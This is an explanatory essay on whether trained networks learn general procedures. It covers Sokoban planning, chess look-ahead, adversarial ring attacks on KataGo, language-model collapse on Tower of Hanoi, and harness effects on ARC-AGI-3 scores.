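The researchers tested the erasing mechanism by turning the negative values positive. This prevented erasure in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant parts of the plan, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold about the next ten steps. They also wiped the path channels' memory between steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Four more networks, trained from different starting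 weights, had the same kinds of channels and filters.

This is much closer to a general algorithm than to a collection of heuristics, because the network builds many different paths by repeating a few operations. Some of that generality comes from the design. A DRC applies the same filters everywhere on the board, so it couldn't easily learn one rule for the top-left corner and another for the centre, much as the network in the chain-following proof couldn't learn separate rules for separate vertices. But the network learned from reward to use those filters to extend paths and erase bad ones, which the design did not require.

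### Larger levels and the limits of the procedure

If the procedure is general, it should also work on larger boards. The original network's output layer accepts only one board size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move. In a public collection, this version solved 221 of the 486 levels that fit within the training size, 38 of the 203 that were larger in one dimension, and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both. The largest levels it solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as the training levels.

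Those figures mix the effects of size and difficulty, and the replacement output agreed with the original only 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. A long zigzag corridor is a cleaner test because the route is obvious and only its length changes. The network solved these levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, regardless of how much computation time it had.

The 2025 analysis explains the failure. A path's activation fades as the path gets longer, because the filters only had to be strong enough for small boards. If each extension kept 90% of the signal, for example, a path would have 35% of its original strength after ten squares and 4% after thirty. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of a level with dead ends, which the unmodified network could not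 solve even at 30 × 30. (The main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but an appendix shows the network stuck in a loop at that setting.)

The network had learned a reusable rule whose strength was tuned to a small board, though its scores alone might have suggested that it had memorized patterns that fit on that board. Making the rule stronger extends its range but also makes wrong paths harder to erase, so no single strength is likely to work at every board size.

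The procedure also falls short of textbook search in how it chooses a path. A* search, for example, adds up the cost of each partial path and estimates the cost that remains, and with a suitable estimate it always finds the shortest solution. The DRC favours whichever path connects first. To show this, the researchers started the network with two nearly complete paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Short paths normally connect first, so this is a good heuristic for saving steps, but it is not a comparison of their lengths. (The mismatch with the reward is harmless here, unlike in agents that keep their skill while pursuing the wrong goal.)

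Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation the definition requires. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network did not search, because they found no sign that it assigned values to complete plans and compared them. The 2025 analysis found that the network holds competing paths at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them, which strengthens the case for search. It doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

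### Looking ahead in chess, and ignoring the result

Researchers found evidence of look-ahead in a far stronger player, Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. They studied the network without the search, when it chooses a move in a single pass. The network had learned to match the results of searches from games that earlier versions played against themselves, which gave it much more detailed feedback than a win or a loss.

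In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The knight move makes sense only if the player foresees the rook move, which is the third move when each side's turns are counted separately.

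The researchers changed each position slightly, then swapped activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. The third move's destination, h4 in this example, mattered unusually often. Swapping it in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, swapping the most sensitive square reduced the log-odds by an average of 0.55. A probe could read the third move's destination from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

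The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting one of its attention values to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that the network uses look-ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines of play.

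*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of look-ahead to the fifth move and weaker traces to the seventh, which seems to be near the network's limit. It also found evidence that the network considers alternative lines of play. When an intervention disrupted the squares for one line, the network often switched to the other line.

However, the mechanism depended heavily on the kind of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. Such captures occurred in 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% before they selected the difficult ones, so their averages mainly describe sacrifices. In some other kinds of position, different heads mattered more or none stood out. Cruz's results suggest that the network handles near and distant moves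 in similar ways but has several specialized routines for different tactics.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the right move if stopped at a middle layer, but its final choice was wrong. It solved 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters. Signs of look-ahead remained in the failed puzzles, where a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved ones.

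The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles the network failed, and in 68.3% it replaced the right move with a quiet one. Later layers also gave more weight to safety. When steered to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously failed.

That recovery rate is less conclusive than it looks. On a separate set of puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover answers the network had already found. Puzzles also favour aggressive moves, because they are written or selected to have a single winning line. Most of the evidence that the final layers override a good answer therefore comes from the fact that the look-ahead stays intact and from where in the network the right move disappears.

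Sandmann and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the training targets favoured the safe move. When they ran the search that generates those targets on the failed puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution. The positions probably never came up, so training didn't correct a preference for safety that works in ordinary games.

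### A circular group that KataGo misjudges

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. A programmed tree search uses these to look ahead. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its estimates were trained mainly on who won, so its training signal was closer to an outcome reward than the one used for Sokoban.

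*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. The first successful version got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. After the researchers blocked that method, a new version learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then captured.

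| KataGo's search per move | Passing trick blocked? | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, where a visit is one pass through the search tree. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used about 14% as much training compute as KataGo and loses to human amateurs.

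KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. It misjudged the position for a long stretch of play, rather than slipping while carrying out a good plan.

People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs.

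### Why more search does not repair the evaluation

KataGo's tree search is a general algorithm that its programmers wrote by hand. However, it usually can't play a game out to the end, so it stops at unfinished positions and relies on the network's estimate of who is winning. If the network misjudges the ring in all those positions, searching more of them gives the same wrong answer until the search reaches the capture.

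Reaching it can take a lot of search. If a player had five plausible moves each turn and searched them evenly, searching 10 million positions would reach only about ten moves ahead. KataGo looks further along promising lines, but it uses the same network to decide which lines are promising. This fits the table, where a roughly 2,400-fold increase in search reduced the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%.

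In the chess puzzles, the winning line is often short, and Leela's full engine finds the right move given enough time to search. Sokoban is even more favourable to planning because a wall or target gives the DRC a clear signal of whether part of a path works, so it depends less on a general evaluation of unfinished positions. In Go, whether a group survives can depend on stones all over the board, and training tests the network's evaluations only on the kinds of group that appear in its games.

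KataGo's planner is not learned, so KataGo alone doesn't show that a learned planner can rely on poor evaluations. The chess network is a closer example because its weights contain both the look-ahead and the preference that overrides it. Together, the cases suggest that we can't predict good play just from finding a planning procedure inside a network. We also need to know how the network evaluates the positions it plans for, and whether training included positions where that evaluation would fail.

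### Patching one ring at a time

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions based on the ring attack. The original adversary soon stopped working. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of 400 games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn to judge whether a group is safe using a local test that fails on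 large groups.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Ring attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The vision transformer also lost, so convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to build the positions that would expose it. They also found a different attack, which leads KataGo to give away two stones and lose much more as a result. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and of a newer ring attack to training before the May 2024 version, but another ring attack still worked against that version.

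The successful rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human player can use the same defence against all of them. But a version of KataGo trained against these attacks could beat nearly every attacker it had trained against and still lose to a slightly different ring. This is what one would expect if training had added rules for particular shapes instead of a general test of whether a ring is in danger.

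The defences generalized to some extent. A new attacker trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, a level of search at which the original attack had worked well against undefended KataGo. The defended network's evaluations were evidently accurate enough for more search to correct many of the remaining errors, but the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

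## Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles that can be made longer

The ring attacks beat KataGo by creating positions that were missing from its training. A larger Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, has the same rules and method and only takes more moves, so a model that has learned the method should in principle be able to solve a puzzle of any size.

The puzzle has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution is recursive. To move N disks, move the top N − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the N − 1 disks on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, then

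M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are on the spare peg. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767.

A solver can find which disk to move without keeping track of the recursion, by writing the move's number in binary and counting the zeros at the end. Move 12 is 1100, which ends in two zeros, so it moves the third-smallest disk. Each move takes very little work, and the difficulty is making thousands of them without a mistake.

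### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, tested the reasoning models of the time on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue pieces swap sides along a row in (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

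The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from it, and o3-mini at two settings. Each had 25 attempts at each size. A program checked every move and accepted any valid solution, even if it was longer than necessary.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. On Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Versions of Claude and DeepSeek that did not reason first did as well as the reasoning versions or better on the smallest puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Both versions failed on the largest. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size where their accuracy collapsed, although most were well below their token limits.

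Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included pseudocode for the recursive solution, and the same happened on Checker Jumping when its pseudocode was supplied. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them. The Checker Jumping result is weak support for this, because the pseudocode describes a search that tries legal moves and backtracks from dead ends. A model that followed it correctly would still have a lot of searching to do.

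### Room to write, impossible crossings and programs

Critics objected that a long solution may not fit in a model's answer. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) estimates eight tokens per move, so 13 disks need about 65,500 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek could use. Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that the collapse began far below this limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came about 40 or 50 moves into a 255-move solution.

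*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) suggests that models choose to stop early, and cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Stopping early could explain unfinished lists of moves, and perhaps the falling token use, but not wrong moves in the first fifth of a solution.

Lawsen published a short reply with preliminary experiments and credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. In an earlier version, Lawsen assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would fill 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, almost exactly where accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. With the estimate corrected, models would reach the limit at 12 or 13 disks, which removes most of the case that a hard token limit caused the collapse.

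However, the comment was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The Apple researchers had counted models as failing these unsolvable puzzles. They have since dropped them, noting that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because one actor and their agent can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no crossing can break the rule, and 100 pairs need 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings. A boat for three is too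 small for this pattern, so the solver has to search for a sequence that works. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty, and a model that can repeat a simple pattern for nearly 200 moves may fail on a much shorter puzzle that requires search.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so asking for code is a poor test of reasoning. A correct program is a general algorithm, so these models can evidently write one. But this doesn't show that they can carry it out step by step, since a person can copy out a famous short program without being able to follow it by hand.

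In an example from Khan and colleagues, o4-mini had to do more than recall a program. Without tools, it failed on River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o could solve this puzzle, typically by exhaustive search. Exhaustive search was impractical with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o carried out a flawed plan without detecting the flaw. o4-mini also started with a flawed plan, but it simulated the plan, found that it failed and switched to moving people in pairs. These results come from individual conversations and don't measure success rates, but they show o4-mini finding a general method that it had not started with.

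Access to tools also matters when the answer fits comfortably within a model's token limit. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) choose puzzle sizes to suit each model's limit. Across 44 kinds of task, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81% without tools, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano's fell by 43.95%.

### A few moves at a time

Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently from about eight disks when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked it for only a few moves at a time, which should have helped if the trouble were the length of the answer. Each request started from the position the last one had reached, and they ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model also used fewer tokens per request on the largest puzzles, although no single request required a long answer. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks.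 They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make every move through a software tool. The tool blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, so the models did not have to keep track of the disks. Yet their accuracy collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often got stuck in loops. The software around a model can evidently lower its score as well as raise it. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact sizes at which accuracy collapsed are uncertain.

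The tool supplied the disks' positions, so losing track of them can't explain these failures. The models may know the solution mainly as a sequence that begins at the starting position, and may be unable to work out the next move from partway through. Their knowledge would then be much narrower than the recursive program suggests.

But the models also saw their full history of moves, including the bad ones. Sinha and colleagues found with their running totals that mistakes in the history lead to more mistakes in models that answer without reasoning first. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when given a correct history. Bad moves in the history could have contributed to the loops in Su and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model positions from the middle of a solution without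 the history.

### Whether small slips explain the collapse

Khan and colleagues also object that the Apple researchers didn't compare their results with what occasional mistakes alone would produce. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, it solves the ten-disk puzzle with probability 0.999^1023, or about 36%. For fifteen disks, the probability is about 6 in a quadrillion. To have an even chance with fifteen disks, the model could average only about one mistake per 47,000 moves.

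Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. If the chance of an error on each move stays the same, this roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size would succeed 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. A constant error rate per move can therefore look like a sudden collapse on a graph of accuracy against number of disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts. Squaring this gives about 3% for nine disks, or an average of less than one success in 25 attempts, and its accuracy did collapse at nine disks.

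Shojaee and colleagues answer that chance is not the main cause. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, but at temperature zero it always takes the most likely token. R1 still failed at eight disks at temperature zero. In Blocks World, R1 did much worse without the randomness. It failed with four blocks at temperature zero, but with normal sampling it succeeded in 44.1% of attempts at that size and did not collapse completely until 30 blocks.

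This rules out less than it seems to. The standard eight-disk puzzle has only one starting position, so at temperature zero the model gives essentially one answer, and a single mistake in 255 moves turns the score from 100% to 0%. Mistakes can also occur without random token choice, since a network that slightly miscalculates its most likely token will make the same mistake every time.

Their better argument comes from the short puzzles. The models failed at Checker Jumping with four pieces of each colour, which takes 24 moves, and at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. A model would have to get about one move in four wrong for slips alone to reduce its success rate on an 11-move puzzle to 5%. A model that makes so many mistakes probably doesn't know how to choose its moves.

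If a model is equally likely to make a mistake on every move, its first mistake should come after about the same number of moves on average, however many disks the puzzle has. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Single attempts could easily differ this much by chance, but averages over 25 attempts should not. Shojaee and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the model applies its strategy inconsistently.

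Slips need not be independent, though. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that a model's attention is slightly off in a similar way throughout a task. The resulting error grows with the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token only when the error crosses a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, the chance of completing c steps is

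accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. (The full formula has another parameter, for the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong.) If we choose r so that both accounts give 90% at 100 steps, they compare as follows:

| Steps | Independent slips | Accumulating error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 81% | 44% |
| 400 | 66% | 13% |

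With accumulating error, the model is almost perfect on short tasks and then deteriorates quickly, with no change in its method.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In their version of Tower of Hanoi, the models had to give the first c moves for ten disks. The researchers shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would be wrong, and gave the models the binary rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed along the predicted curve as c grew. A formula that assumed independent errors did not fit the data well.

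Because the prompt supplied the rule, these failures are good evidence that poor execution alone can produce a collapse. They are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, since a formula with two adjustable parameters can fit many smooth declines. In one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers in its own way, the formula did not fit at all, but it did fit once the researchers prescribed the steps. They suspect that the model had been using different methods for different lengths, as one would expect if it had no single general procedure.

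How far a model can go before it slips varies enormously. In the test by Sinha and colleagues where GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 additions in one turn, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 120, all at an accuracy of at least 80%. If slips are independent, GPT-5's figure implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. A model that moved disks this reliably would solve eleven disks about 81% of the time, but fifteen disks only about 3%. (This is a rough comparison, because adding a number and moving a disk are different operations.)

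### Results from 2026

By April 2026, newer models could solve many of these puzzles at sizes where older ones failed, but they still had limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at five or six levels of difficulty. The models could not use tools, and a program checked their answers. Across all puzzles and levels, GPT-5 Pro gave a valid answer about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's study, did much worse.

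No model was best at everything. On Tower of Hanoi, every model solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro, the best model overall, failed that level, but it solved logic problems (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions) up to the sixth level and got further than any other model on Checker Jumping. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level. On a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level and no model passed the fifth.

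Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics. They reason that a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, whereas one that relies on heuristics should collapse suddenly. But each level of Tower of Hanoi requires many more moves, so even a model with a real algorithm would collapse suddenly if it made errors at a fixed rate per move. The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence of heuristics. A model with one general method of searching and checking would probably not be so good at one kind of puzzle and so poor at another, though the models could still have a separate general method for some puzzles.

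Some failures may also be due to formatting, because a single malformed entry made an answer count as wrong. This may have affected the results on Sudoku, where almost every model failed at every level. Stronger models have been released since, so the levels at which these models failed are not the current limits.

### What failure on a long puzzle can mean

A model that scores zero on a long puzzle may not know the procedure, may know it but make a mistake carrying it out, or may decline to write out the full solution. The model's answers usually differ between these cases, even though the score is the same.

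If a model declines to continue, its moves should be correct up to the point where it stops, and it may describe the remaining pattern or offer a program. It should also give more correct moves when asked for the next stretch. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with eight or more disks even when asked for only a short stretch of moves, which counts against this explanation, although other models may well have cut their answers short.

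If a model slips, its wrong moves should come at different points in different attempts, and it should do better when software tracks the position for it. Supplying the rule should make little difference. Results on the shuffled Tower of Hanoi fit this account best, as do o4-mini's errors on Checker Jumping in *LEAD*, where the prompt supplied the optimal strategy.

A model that hasn't learned the procedure should fail even when the puzzle is short and the current position is in its context. The 2025 models' failures on 11-move river crossings fit this description. The loops in Tower of Hanoi may fit it too, but this is less certain.

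More than one of these can be true of the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write a correct program for fifteen disks and follow the solution by itself for about 100 moves, but it got stuck in loops when it had to choose each move separately. It could write down a general algorithm but not reliably use it, and we can't tell which of these abilities failed first from the point where its accuracy reached zero.

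## Unfamiliar games and open mathematical problems

Algorithms textbooks explain how to solve Tower of Hanoi, so a model that fails at it may only be bad at carrying out a method it has read about. Two other tests require the model to find the method itself, either by playing games without being told the rules or by trying to prove statements that no mathematician has proved.

### Games without instructions

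ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games that ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, launched in March 2026. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses a key, clicks a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and draw only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game's first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

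Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. They also avoided games that get harder by repeating a single mechanic at larger sizes, as Tower of Hanoi does.

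The score rewards players who learn a game in few moves. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median for the people who finished that level, with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last level is worth a third of the total. Only actions in the game count, and the model can think for as long as it likes between them.

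ARC Prize says that people can solve all of its games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. It excluded games that fewer people finished. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### A maze with guards and patrols

One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player could begin by pressing each key and comparing the grid before and after to learn what the keys move and what blocks the way. The player could then get through the maze by drawing a map and searching for a route.

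The guards require rules for combat, and the patrols make timing matter. If a patrol walks back and forth along four squares, it repeats its route every six turns, so a square that is safe now may not be safe two turns later. A maze with 100 open squares then has 600 combinations of place and time to search.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra handled this game when it could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then one with combat rules, then one that modelled the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This comparison would be useful in any game, because a wrong guess about a rule eventually produces a wrong prediction.

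### From under 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the hidden games. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of its model's poor performance to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell.

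OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes old material. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that standard conditions keep comparisons between models fair, according to the news site The Decoder.

This complicates an earlier diagnosis. In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and The Decoder summarized the analysis in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. At least in GPT-5.5, some of what looked like poor reasoning may have been forgetting.

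ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The provider adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts long histories. In the table, the standard-harness score for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's report on that model. The other three standard-harness scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which takes them from the foundation's announcement of 4 December. The adapter scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

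| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's list does not label the harness for Claude Fable 5.2, but 97.7% can't be its standard score.)

Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two months.

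With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes people who never finished the level, which makes the comparison harder for the model. However, the comparison counts only actions, so a model could try out many plans in its reasoning before each action and the score would not show it. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

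### What the harness supplies

The adapter gives the model access to its own earlier thinking, but no rules or strategy. This access mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

An odd result in the standard harness also supports this. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. This may be because, without private reasoning, it did more of its thinking in its replies. The harness carries replies over to the next turn but not private reasoning, so some of that thinking would have been lost at low effort.

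Astra's score in the standard harness could reflect either inefficient play or unfinished levels. A model would get about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the median person, and 67% on a five-level game if it matched the median on four levels and never finished the fifth. ARC Prize observes that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so Astra probably lost most of the missing points on levels it did not work out.

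Learning a game takes many turns of guessing, testing and remembering the result. If the harness deletes the guesses, the procedure breaks down, even with the same weights. Similarly, a model doing long addition needs to see its earlier columns to continue. The competence measured by the adapter therefore depends on both the weights and the retained text.

ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with notes alone. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% suggests that writing good notes is partly a skill. OpenAI's models may have had less reason to learn it, since the company trains them with their reasoning retained. A person who lost their memory before every move and had only a notebook to rely on would presumably do worse too.

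Some harnesses supply much more than memory. Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, directs a model to write the game's rules as a program, test the program against past observations and plan with it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games without any change to its weights. The score is somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Still, the model could evidently do each part of the work. It had lacked the overall procedure, or enough memory to follow one, and people provided both through the harness.

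A procedure written by people can also be narrow. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

### Rules for each game, or a way of finding rules

Astra's notes partly show how it works out a game. ARC Prize found that it described what was on the board, how the parts interacted and what to do next in a compact symbolic shorthand that it invented as it played. In a game with adjustable mechanisms that Astra referred to by colour number, one plan read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. In another game, it recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Other models had written similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and contained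 more information.

This looks like a general procedure for building game-specific ones. In each game, the model works out which features of the board matter, writes down rules for how they change, and uses those rules to plan. Only the features and rules differ between games. The notes don't prove that the model plays this way. When the adapter is in use, ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that Astra carries forward, so the runs with the best scores have the least readable evidence. In the standard harness, one could test whether the model follows its notes by changing a rule in them and checking whether its next moves change to match.

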